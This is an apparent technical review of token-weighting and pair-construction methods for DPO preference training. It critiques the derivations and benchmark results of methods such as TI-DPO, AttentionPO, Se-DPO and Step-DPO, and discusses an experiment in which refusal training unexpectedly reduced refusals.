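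ConfPO can make the damage to a shared token worse. In the earlier example, "Australia" has a probability of 0.9 in the chosen context and 0.3 in the rejected one. If the average token probability is about 0.8 in both responses, ConfPO drops the chosen copy and keeps the rejected one. The score of "Australia" in the chosen context then falls by 0.56, compared with 0.46 under DPO, because the chosen copy no longer pushes it up.

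### Sensitivity and position

Yang and colleagues' method, TI-DPO, combines two signals. The first is how much the score of the model's most likely next token at the end of a response changes when each earlier token's input embedding changes slightly. The second is a bell curve over positions that peaks in the middle of the response, which they intend to offset the tendency of language models to neglect the middle of a text.

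The first signal measures influence on the last prediction, which in a complete answer may be a full stop or an end marker, so it has no direct connection to the preference. The second signal does not depend on content.

How much sensitivity and position each contribute to a token's weight depends on whether the bell curve over positions is divided by its sum, which is unclear. Yang and colleagues divide the sensitivities by their sum, so in a 200-token response they average 0.005. The bell curve as printed averages about 0.6, so in an equal mixture position would count about 120 times as much as sensitivity. If the curve is also divided by its sum, the weights in every response add up to 1, which is equivalent to using a far smaller β in long responses. But many of the weights that Yang and colleagues plot are between 0.2 and 0.8, which is too large if the weights add up to 1.

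Across six accuracy benchmarks and three models, TI-DPO averaged 62.3 and DPO averaged 57.7. TI-DPO also adds a loss term that pulls newly generated text towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. In an ablation on Llama-3.2-3B, the average over six categories was 54.0 before training, 56.6 with equal weights and 60.7 with the full method. Removing only the bell curve lowered the full method's average to 58.5, so the curve accounts for about half of the weights' contribution.

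### Attention while judging

AttentionPO, the method of Huang and colleagues, gives the reference model both responses without their preference labels and has it answer "A" or "B" to indicate which is better. Each response token's weight is the attention it receives in the last layer when the model produces this answer. (Attention determines how much information one position takes from another.) Huang and colleagues average the results over both orders of the responses, then rescale them so that the weights in each response average 1. They reset the first token's weight to 1 because models give that token a lot of attention whatever it is.

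The resulting weights are very uneven. In the base model's chosen responses, the largest weight in each response averages about 12 per cent of the total, roughly 33 times an equal share. Seven of the ten most heavily weighted tokens are words such as "True", "No" and "Positive".

The experiment in which Huang and colleagues tested OTPO also included AttentionPO and TI-DPO:

| Model | Method | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | AlpacaEval (raw) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
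|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Before preference training | 9.20 | 4.63 | 5.47 | 9.92 |
| Base | DPO | 22.88 | 17.70 | 6.54 | 38.54 |
| Base | TI-DPO | 9.94 | 4.77 | 5.29 | 10.14 |
| Base | SimPO | 32.26 | 29.11 | 6.13 | 47.01 |
| Base | AttentionPO | 21.55 | 20.23 | 6.52 | 49.72 |
| Instruct | Before preference training | 33.60 | 32.60 | 6.78 | 37.57 |
| Instruct | DPO | 49.02 | 44.72 | 6.73 | 53.98 |
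| Instruct | TI-DPO | 35.41 | 34.57 | 6.80 | 38.73 |
| Instruct | SimPO | 56.79 | 47.73 | 6.51 | 54.94 |
| Instruct | AttentionPO | 60.77 | 58.29 | 7.19 | 52.06 |

AttentionPO raised the instruct model's length-controlled win rate by almost 12 points over DPO but scored two points lower on Arena-Hard. On the base model, the pattern was reversed. TI-DPO barely changed either model, possibly because its weights may have summed to 1 in this implementation, which would make training very weak.

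It is unclear whether AttentionPO works by identifying the tokens that affect the judge's preference. Attention from the first layer gave better results than attention from the middle layers, though the last layer was best. In the first layer, the model hasn't yet combined information from different positions, so attention there can reflect only which tokens occur and where. Part of the benefit may therefore come from emphasising certain kinds of words. Shuffling the weights within each response would be a useful control.

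### Weights that change during training

*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) recalculates its token weights at every step after a warm-up period. A small network computes each weight from the size of the token's log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. The weights in each response average 1.

They treat each log-ratio as a noisy measurement of the token's true reward. For a given amount of signal, the noise in the margin is lowest when each token's weight is proportional to the size of its reward divided by the variance of its noise. If two tokens have rewards of 2 and 1 and equal noise, their weights should be in the ratio 2:1. If the first token's noise variance is four times the second's, the ratio becomes 1:2.

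The true rewards are unknown, so Se-DPO uses the model's own log-ratios instead. This creates a feedback loop. If a token's probability changes by accident, the token receives more weight, and its probability may change further. Zhao and colleagues argue that early estimates are noisy but become stable with training. Only about a third of the tokens with the highest weights early in training were still among the highest at the end.

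On Llama 3 8B, Se-DPO reached a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 50.6 per cent, compared with 40.8 for DPO and 41.2 for a version of Se-DPO with static weights. This is good evidence for updating the weights, at least on that benchmark. On MT-Bench, however, Se-DPO scored 6.9, below both DPO (8.2) and the model before preference training (7.9).

Sparse masks are another way to learn weights. Yuan and colleagues suggest learning a mask that keeps only a few tokens, to remedy the entanglement of the two responses' gradients. According to Zhao and colleagues, SparsePO learns masks over the tokens' contributions to the penalty for diverging from the reference model. A mask could reduce the loss without improving the language model, for example by hiding tokens in the preferred response whose log-ratio is negative. Any weights trained to lower the same loss as the model carry this risk.

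### The rules applied to the Australia pair

The following table compares the weights for "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and "The capital of Australia is Sydney.", using invented inputs for illustration. For shared words, the chosen weight comes before the rejected weight.

| Method | "capital" | "is" | "Canberra" | "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TIS-DPO | 1 and 1 | 1.11 and 0.90 | 2.72 | 1.65 |
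| ConfPO | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| TI-DPO, position only | 0.52 and 0.52 | 0.85 and 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| AttentionPO | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Se-DPO | 0.44 and 0.33 | 0.44 and 0.33 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

The TIS-DPO row assumes gaps of 0 for "capital", 0.1 for "is", 1 for "Canberra" and −1 for "Sydney". The lower limit raises the gap for "Sydney" to −0.5. The ConfPO row assumes probabilities of at least 0.9 for "capital" and "is", and at most 0.5 for the city names. The AttentionPO weights assume a judge that attends mainly to the city names, and the Se-DPO weights assume that the city names' log-ratios have changed most.

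Four of the five methods emphasise the cities. TI-DPO's bell curve gives more weight to "is" than to the cities because "is" is nearer the middle of the response. In the reordered response, "Sydney is the capital of Australia.", the wrong city comes first and gets a weight of 0.23, while "capital" gets 1.

The methods differ more in what they do to the shared opening. Se-DPO first gives both copies of "capital" the same score, then divides each score by the average for its response. "Sydney" raises the average in the rejected response, so the rejected copy ends up with less weight and "capital" gets a small upward push. ConfPO can give it a much larger push. If "capital" had a probability of 0.81, and the averages were 0.82 in the chosen response and 0.79 in the rejected one, ConfPO would keep only the chosen copy and push it up at full strength. If the averages were swapped, it would push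 the word down.

Most of these rules do nothing for one-token near-synonyms, such as "No" and "Never". ConfPO, AttentionPO and Se-DPO give a one-token response a weight of exactly 1, and TI-DPO's bell curve gives both tokens the same weight, so training would still make "Yes" more likely in the earlier example.

TIS-DPO could prevent this. With weights of 2.72 on "No" and 1.65 on "Never", the hidden state in that example would move 0.31 away from agreement instead of 0.2 toward it. But the best version of TIS-DPO trains its helper models with DPO, so the same problem might distort the weights.

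### When a weighted loss has an exact objective

If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the data and the model are good enough, the model that minimises the standard DPO loss is guaranteed to have the best balance between reward and distance from the reference model. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio over responses the trained model writes, and it is never negative.

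A version of this guarantee holds for some token weights. Suppose the penalty for leaving the reference model has strength β × w at each position, where w depends only on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Define the value of a context as the best reward, minus penalties, that the model can expect from there on. For the best model, every token satisfies:

β × w × token log-ratio = value after the token − value before it

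Adding this up over a whole response cancels the intermediate values, since the value after one token is the value before the next. The value after the last token is the response's reward. With c for the log-ratios of a response of m tokens, this leaves:

β × (w₁c₁ + … + wₘcₘ) = reward − value of the prompt

As in standard DPO, the term for the prompt cancels when the two responses are compared, which gives the weighted DPO loss. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues derived the case where all weights are 1.

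Because of the condition on w, identical openings get the same weights, so they still cancel exactly. The condition also requires "Canberra" and "Sydney" to have equal weights after "The capital of Australia is". Under the theory, a method can emphasise that position, but it cannot give the wrong city more weight than the right one.

Few published rules meet the condition that a token's weight depends only on the tokens before it. Huang and colleagues mention D²PO, which gives more weight to tokens earlier in the response, and a fixed decay by position would meet the condition. So would weights based only on the reference model's uncertainty at each position. But Se-DPO also uses the token's own log-ratio and the average over the response, and neither can be computed from the earlier tokens alone. Dividing by response length also breaks the condition, because the length isn't known until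 the response ends.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their derivation is an approximation. They optimise the reward at each position separately, which leaves a term for each context that generally doesn't cancel between the two responses, even with fixed penalty strengths. Including later rewards in the value of each context removes this problem for weights that meet the condition.

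A second problem with their derivation is that the loss contains the reciprocal of the weight the derivation implies. Suppose choosing a token raises the value by 0.2, and β is 0.1. The best model's log-ratio for that token is 2 if the weight is 1, but only 1 if the weight is 2. A higher weight in the loss thus corresponds to a stricter penalty and a smaller final change. Zhao and colleagues want important tokens to have a looser penalty, but their loss gives them a higher weight.

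Huang and colleagues accept that a higher weight means a stricter penalty, and argue that important tokens need one because training rewards excessive changes to them the most. In practice, where training would eventually converge may matter less than how the model changes along the way. A higher weight also gives a token a larger update at the start of training, and training can be short. Liu and colleagues, for example, make only one pass over the data.

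### What goes wrong when the weight depends on the token

Suppose the only possible responses are "Canberra" and "Sydney", the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and both have the same reward. The best model should keep both probabilities at 0.5. Now suppose "Canberra" has a penalty weight of 1.5 and "Sydney" a weight of 0.5. The model that maximises reward minus the weighted penalty produces "Canberra" only 29 per cent of the time.

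This happens because the weighted penalty is no longer a distance. At 29 and 71 per cent it is negative (about −0.11 × β), so moving away from the reference improves the objective. "Sydney" ends up more likely because raising its probability adds little to the penalty, while lowering the probability of "Canberra" reduces the penalty a lot.

The usual weighted DPO loss omits a term that follows from the exact solution for one-token responses. That solution satisfies β × w × log-ratio = reward − β × w − a constant. In standard DPO, β × w is the same for both responses and cancels, but with unequal weights, β × (chosen weight − rejected weight) remains.

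AttentionPO's derivation has this problem. Huang and colleagues follow the steps of the original DPO proof with weighted log-probabilities, and acknowledge that the result is only near-optimal. The original proof works because the distribution the responses are sampled from is the same as the one inside the logarithm. Weighting changes only the one inside the logarithm.

They therefore prove a limit on how far their solution can be from the true optimum. They measure this by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of responses. The limit approaches zero as the weights approach 1, but AttentionPO's weights are far from 1. With a maximum weight of 33, responses of 269 tokens and log-ratios of up to 0.1 per token, the limit is about 59, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

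The proof also works by showing that both models are close to the standard DPO solution, so even with milder weights it would guarantee only that AttentionPO stays close to DPO, not that it improves on DPO. Being only near-optimal is an advantage in the two-city example, where the weighted loss would leave an indifferent model at 0.5. This is more sensible than the true optimum of the objective that the loss approximates.

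### The importance-sampling argument

Liu and colleagues justify TIS-DPO in a different way, through importance sampling, a technique for estimating averages over one set of data from another. They argue as follows:

1. DPO would be most stable on ideal data, in which the tokens at every position have the same expected reward (one value for chosen responses and a lower one for rejected responses).
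2. The ideal data closest to the real data divides each token's real probability by a weight that depends on its reward.
3. Dividing each real token's contribution by this weight therefore gives the average over the ideal data.
4. Applying this correction to the reward term of the RLHF objective, and then solving for the reward, leads to a loss in which the weight multiplies the token's log-ratio.

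For example, suppose that after "is" the chosen responses contain "Canberra" 60 per cent of the time, with a reward of 1, and "Sydney" 40 per cent of the time, with a reward of 0. With the setting Liu and colleagues use for chosen responses, the weights are 1.69 for "Canberra" and 0.62 for "Sydney". The ideal data contains "Canberra" 36 per cent of the time and "Sydney" 64 per cent. It is "ideal" only in the sense that it is evenly rewarded across positions.

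The argument fails because its second and fourth steps rest on assumptions that are compatible only in standard DPO. The second step requires different weights for "Canberra" and "Sydney", but the derivation of the fourth assumes that every token at a position has the same weight. If the weight were the same, the probabilities would still have to sum to 1 after being divided by it, so the weight would have to be 1.

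The derivation also switches from tokens in the data to tokens the model generates, and these weights are not the right correction for generated tokens. In the theory, the constants in the weight formula depend on the context, but Liu and colleagues use fixed values in their experiments. The importance-sampling argument may have led to a useful rule, but it doesn't show that the rule optimises the ideal objective.

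Yang and colleagues give two theorems about TI-DPO. The first states that its loss is lower than DPO's, assuming that unimportant tokens contribute only random noise and that weighting leaves the average margin unchanged. In the printed formula, the weights are below 1 even on important tokens, so they shrink the average margin and break the second assumption. A lower loss also doesn't imply a better model, because the two losses are different functions. For example, doubling every weight lowers the loss on any pair with a positive margin without changing the model. The second theorem states that TI-DPO achieves a higher reward for the same total divergence. This gain comes from changing unimportant tokens less, so it depends on the weights identifying those tokens correctly.

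### Weights that depend on the other response or the label

In the Bradley–Terry model, each response has one reward, whatever it competes against. Weights can violate this in two ways.

| What the weight depends on | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and earlier tokens | Fixed decay by position | Exact objective |
| Any part of the same response | ConfPO, TI-DPO, Se-DPO | One score per response, but no exact penalty |
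| Both responses | AAO, OTPO, AttentionPO | A response's score changes with its competitor |
| Which response the judge preferred | TIS-DPO, GAW-PO | The probabilities of the two possible judgements may not add up to 1 |

If token weights depend on both responses, an answer such as "Canberra" can have one score against "Sydney" and another against "Melbourne". The loss may then imply that a first answer beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. No set of rewards is consistent with such a cycle. AttentionPO's stated objective can't include these weights because it evaluates one response at a time, so the judge has no second response to read.

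Weights based on the label cause a more basic contradiction, because the two responses' probabilities of winning can add up to more or less than 100 per cent. Suppose β is 1, and two responses have total log-ratios of +2 and +1. Standard DPO gives the first a 73 per cent chance of winning and the second 27 per cent. If every rejected token instead gets a weight of 0.5, roughly GAW-PO's average, the probabilities depend on which response is labelled as chosen. When the first is chosen, the weighted margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives it an 82 per cent chance. When the second is chosen, the margin is 1 − 1 = 0, which gives it a 50 per cent chance, so the two probabilities add up to 132 per cent.

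The contradiction affects training when judges disagree. If they split evenly between two responses, standard DPO makes no change on average at the start of training, since each response is chosen half the time and rejected half the time. With a weight of 0.5 on rejected tokens, the upward push on a response when it is chosen is twice as strong as the downward push when it is rejected. Training then pushes towards making both responses more likely, although the judges overall prefer neither.

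## Changing the preference pairs instead of the weights

Every method discussed so far keeps the preference pairs fixed and changes how much each token counts. A developer can instead change the pairs, or add a loss term that helps keep the probability of the whole chosen response high. Researchers disagree about how to change the pairs. Some remove pairs whose responses are too similar, while others deliberately create pairs whose responses differ as little as possible.

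### Refusal training that backfired

Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench dataset. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both had the same label, the ranking model PairRM chose the preferred one.

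Training had the opposite of the intended effect. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, with similar falls on prompts held back for testing. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so PairRM's preferences did not cause the falls.

The problem was that both models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals for over 70 per cent of the prompts. When asked for an email advertising a pyramid scheme, Llama refused in both answers, in slightly different words, and ended each with "Is there something else I can help you with?" After training, it wrote the email. The pair resembles "No" and "Never" in the earlier example, where the two answers differed in ways that had little to do with refusing and "Yes" gained probability.

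Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. The first kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar responses, as measured by the lowest CHES scores. They used the averaged version of the score so that length would not decide the ranking. The second added a term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the chosen response. The third replaced the pairs with "gold" responses from a variety of models, labelled by human raters. All three prevented the fall in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more than the added term did.

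The table shows how the average log-probability of the chosen responses changed during training.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with added likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on gold responses | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

Filtering reduced likelihood displacement, but the chosen refusals still became much less likely. The models nevertheless refused more often, so the lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals. The added term kept the chosen refusals likely but increased refusals less than filtering did. The probability of the chosen response is therefore a poor measure of whether training has worked.

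The earlier output vectors, (−1, 1) for "No", (−1.2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes", show how this can happen. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Yes" moves the hidden state along (−2, 0), which raises the score of "No" by 2 but that of "Never" by 2.4, and lowers that of "Yes" by 2. If "Never" was already much more likely than "No", the probability of "No" could fall while the total probability of refusals rose.

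A simpler filter, keeping only the pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, might have worked as well, and it would have used labels that the researchers already had. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate. The score would be more useful for data without such labels, but filtering by it discards most of the pairs. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept.

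Token weights would not obviously help with the pyramid-scheme pair. AAO would remove the closing sentence that both answers share, leaving the training signal on the words that differ, which are mostly different ways of declining. A pair like this contains almost no information about whether to refuse, however its tokens are weighted.

Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently benign there. They don't claim that every dataset needs filtering.

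### Adding a likelihood term

The added term in the refusal experiment is −λ × log P(chosen), the loss from supervised fine-tuning multiplied by a constant λ. Razin and colleagues prove that this term always pushes the chosen response upward, by λ times the squared length of that response's gradient.

The right size for λ depends on the pair. Take the earlier example in which the squared gradient lengths are 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and their inner product is 5. DPO alone changes the two log-probabilities by −1 and −4. Let k be λ divided by the coefficient that all tokens in the pair share. With the extra term, the changes become:

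chosen: −1 + 4k

rejected: −4 + 5k

The probability of the chosen response rises if k is above 0.25, and that of the rejected response still falls if k is below 0.8. At the start of training with β = 0.1, the shared coefficient is 0.05, so λ has to lie between 0.0125 and 0.04 to meet both conditions.

This range shifts during training because λ stays the same while the DPO coefficient shrinks, to about 0.005 at a margin of 30. If the gradients haven't changed, a λ of 0.02 now gives a k of about 4, and both responses become more likely. The rejected response rises faster because the inner product of the two gradients is larger than the squared length of the chosen response's gradient. A term that helps at the start can therefore work against the preference later.

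According to Razin and colleagues, DPO-Positive (Pal and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the chosen response's log-probability an additional constant factor inside the loss, but only while that log-probability is below its initial value. In the weighted margin, every chosen token has a weight of 1 + λ while the chosen response's total log-ratio is negative, and 1 otherwise. Rejected tokens always have a weight of 1.

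In the same example, with the extra weight, the chosen response changes by 4(1 + λ) − 5 and the rejected one by 5(1 + λ) − 9. With λ = 0.5, the chosen response rises by 1 and the rejected one falls by 1.5. The suitable range for λ is again 0.25 to 0.8, but it no longer shifts with the margin, because the extra push shrinks along with the rest of the DPO gradient. Once the chosen response is back at its initial probability, the extra weight disappears and DPO can lower that probability again, so it would hover around the starting value while the rejected response keeps falling.

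Pal and colleagues linked displacement to small edit distances in controlled settings. They and other groups also saw DPO reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning tests. Razin and colleagues note that displacement is especially harmful on such tests because only a few responses are correct, so almost any probability the preferred response loses goes to a wrong one.

DPO-Positive protects the likelihood of the preferred response in each pair. In the refusal experiment, a plain likelihood term, which offers similar protection, was less effective than removing pairs that didn't express the intended preference. The experiment did not test DPO-Positive itself.

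### Revising one response

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu et al., 2024) argues for making the two answers in each pair more similar. Two independently written answers differ in many ways unrelated to quality, and DPO can use any of these differences to reduce its loss. If one answer is a light revision of the other, a larger share of the differences should relate to quality.

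Contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR) uses an answer from the model in training as the rejected response. A stronger model then revises it as little as possible to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging, and the revision becomes the chosen response. In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct counts two Paris restaurants in a table of five, and GPT-4 Turbo corrects the number to three. The revision also rewords several sentences and adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

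D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each. Besides the revised pairs, they used:

- two answers from Llama itself, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge
- existing answers from other models, with the judgements that came with UltraFeedback
- an answer from Llama as the rejected response and a separately written one from GPT-4 Turbo as the chosen response

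The researchers tested the models on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the gain in percentage points at the best of 18 checkpoints. "Overlap" is the number of tokens that both responses contain, divided by the number that either contains. APO-zero is a different loss, which the researchers designed to keep the chosen response likely.

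| Pairs | Overlap | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised | 43% | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Two Llama answers | 39% | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Other models' answers | 18% | +1.10 | +4.30 | +0.80 | +4.65 |
| Separate GPT-4 Turbo answer | 24% | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |

The best evidence that similarity helps comes from comparing the first row with the last. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in both, but DPO on the revised pairs in the first row gave scores 5.6 points higher on the June questions and 8.2 points higher on the August ones. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses in the last row improved the model by 2.45 and 5.05 points, so the losses under DPO came from contrasting those responses with very different answers, not from their quality.

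With DPO, the revised pairs had no such advantage over pairs of two answers from Llama itself. They were 3.5 points behind on the June questions and about level on the August ones. They were ahead only with APO-zero, by 3.0 and 0.6 points. The overlap was nearly the same in both datasets, so this comparison tests the effect of who wrote the chosen response more than the effect of similarity. The revised responses share fewer than half of their distinct tokens with the originals, so they are much less similar than the pairs in the controlled experiments on displacement, which differ by one word.

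The headline gain of 7.65 points calls for some caution because the researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same questions on which they reported the result. The average gain over all checkpoints was 2.93 points. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama's own answers produced the best result, a gain of 7.6 points, compared with 5.1 for the revised pairs with APO-zero.

### What a different loss changes

Unlike DPO, APO-zero has a separate term for each response:

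loss = −σ(β × chosen total) + σ(β × rejected total)

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues write that this loss explicitly pushes the likelihood of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. But the same parameters determine both likelihoods, so changing one also changes the other. When training begins, both totals are zero and both terms have the same coefficient, 0.25β. The first step therefore has the same direction as a DPO step, and if that step would make the chosen response less likely under DPO, it would also do so under APO-zero.

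APO-zero differs from DPO later in training, because each of its coefficients is largest when that response's total is zero and shrinks as the total moves away from zero in either direction. In the example with squared lengths of 4 and 9, the chosen response's probability stops falling once the rejected coefficient drops below four fifths of the chosen one. With β = 0.1 and a chosen total of −2, this happens when the rejected total reaches about −10. APO-zero is then in effect giving rejected tokens a lower weight than chosen ones, which DPO never does.

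The training curves fit this calculation. On held-out pairs from all four datasets, DPO at first behaved like APO-zero, with high totals for both responses, and later like APO-down, a loss designed to lower both. Because the coefficients are separate, a shared opening no longer cancels, and it gets a net upward push as the rejected total moves further from zero.

Raising the likelihood of the chosen response helps only if that response is good enough. Models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80 per cent of the chosen responses in the UltraFeedback pairs. APO-down gave the best result on both sets of questions with those pairs (+2.70 and +4.80), but with the revised pairs it made the model worse, even at the best checkpoint. A likelihood term would make weak chosen responses more likely, just as it does strong ones.

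It is uncertain how much the loss matters for revised pairs. With these pairs, APO-zero beat DPO by 7.1 points on the June questions but by only 0.9 on the August ones. Averaged over all checkpoints, the leads were closer together, at 4.6 and 1.6 points. These results come from a single model, with one training run for each combination of loss and data.

### Two continuations of a correct beginning

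In mathematics, a wrong solution often begins correctly. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, argue that rejecting the whole solution also penalises its correct steps. They build each pair as follows:

1. The model solves a problem in numbered steps, and the researchers keep the solutions with a wrong final answer.
2. GPT-4 or a person finds the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected response.
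3. The model continues several times from the correct steps before it.
4. The first new step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the chosen response, after a check that the step itself is correct.

The method uses the standard DPO loss and treats the correct steps as part of the prompt. DPO's original guarantee therefore applies to the choice of the next step, without the problems that token weights create.

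Standard DPO already cancels an opening that both solutions share, so treating it as part of the prompt changes nothing by itself. The complaint about penalising correct steps applies to independently written solutions, whose correct steps differ in wording or order. When two full solutions share a beginning, Step-DPO differs from standard DPO only by leaving out everything after the contrasted step.

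Step-DPO leaves out the steps after the first error, which could be important. Suppose the wrong step is followed by "The answer is 6" and the correct one by "The answer is 4". Both solutions then contain "The answer is" after they first differ, and shared words in that position made the chosen response less likely in Yuan and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments. Leaving out the later steps removes these words, and it also avoids penalising steps that follow correctly from an earlier mistake.

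With 5,000 pairs, accuracy on the MATH test changed as follows:

| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

The test has 5,000 problems, so each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points. The evidence for an advantage over DPO is therefore weak for the smaller model and somewhat stronger for the larger one. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the shared beginning from the effect of omitting the ending.

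Later methods keep the shared beginning but find and use the steps differently. The 2026 survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* describes a general shift towards comparing single steps, including a method that generates errors from a chosen step onwards. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses Step-DPO as a baseline and replaces GPT-4 with a step-labelling model trained on whether completions from each step reach the right answer. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) object that Step-DPO ignores every step except the first wrong one, and they use a similar model to give each step its own reward.

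*GPO* (2025) links preference pairs that share a beginning to weighting. Each pair compares two possible next steps, and the better step is the one with the higher advantage (how much it improves on the model's average next step). The model that minimises the DPO loss on these pairs also solves a problem in which each step's log-probability has weight exp(advantage/β). A step whose advantage equals β therefore counts about 2.7 times as much as an average one. The weights come from the comparisons in the data, so there is no need to estimate them from similarity.

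### When similar pairs help

The advice conflicts partly because it concerns different kinds of similarity. The table compares the main cases. The entries in its second column are judgements based on how the researchers made the pairs, not measurements.

| Pairs | Shared text after the first difference | What differs | Who wrote the chosen response | Result with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two refusals | Often a closing sentence | Mostly wording | The model itself | Fewer refusals |
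| Revised answers | A lot | Corrections and wording | A stronger model | Small to moderate gain |
| Step-DPO | Only within the step | A correct and a wrong step | The model itself | Small gain |

In theory, the position of the shared text has a clear effect, but the direct evidence comes from the GPT-2 experiments. Researchers could test this in a larger model by adding the same closing sentence to both steps in Step-DPO pairs. If position matters, the added sentence should increase displacement, even though it doesn't change which step is right.

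The meaning of the remaining differences seems to matter at least as much. Teaching a model to prefer a correct number over an incorrect one is useful even when the two have similar vectors, whereas teaching it to prefer one polite refusal over another is not. The refusal experiment supports this, because same-label pairs did damage and the filtered pairs, which were mostly of mixed type, did not. But the responses in the filtered pairs also differed more in their hidden states, so the experiment can't separate the effect of meaning from that of vector similarity.

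A low initial probability for the chosen response could help or hinder training. A response that is already likely has a small gradient, so the gradient of a similar but less likely rejected response can more easily outweigh it. Revised pairs are less prone to this, since the rejected answer is the model's own and likely, while the revision is unlikely. Yet when Lai and colleagues used steps that GPT-4 had corrected, Qwen2-7B reached only 55.1 per cent on MATH, compared with 55.8 with its own correct steps. They argue that raising the probability of unfamiliar wording through training is difficult. The formula for a single training step suggests the opposite, because unlikely tokens get larger updates. The difference in scores is also no bigger than the sampling error.

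Only the loss has been tested directly on identical pairs, by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues. Their results suggest that a developer who makes revised pairs should also consider a loss that keeps the probability of the chosen response from falling. When both responses were refusals, adding a likelihood term also prevented the damage, but the model still learned little from these pairs about when to refuse.
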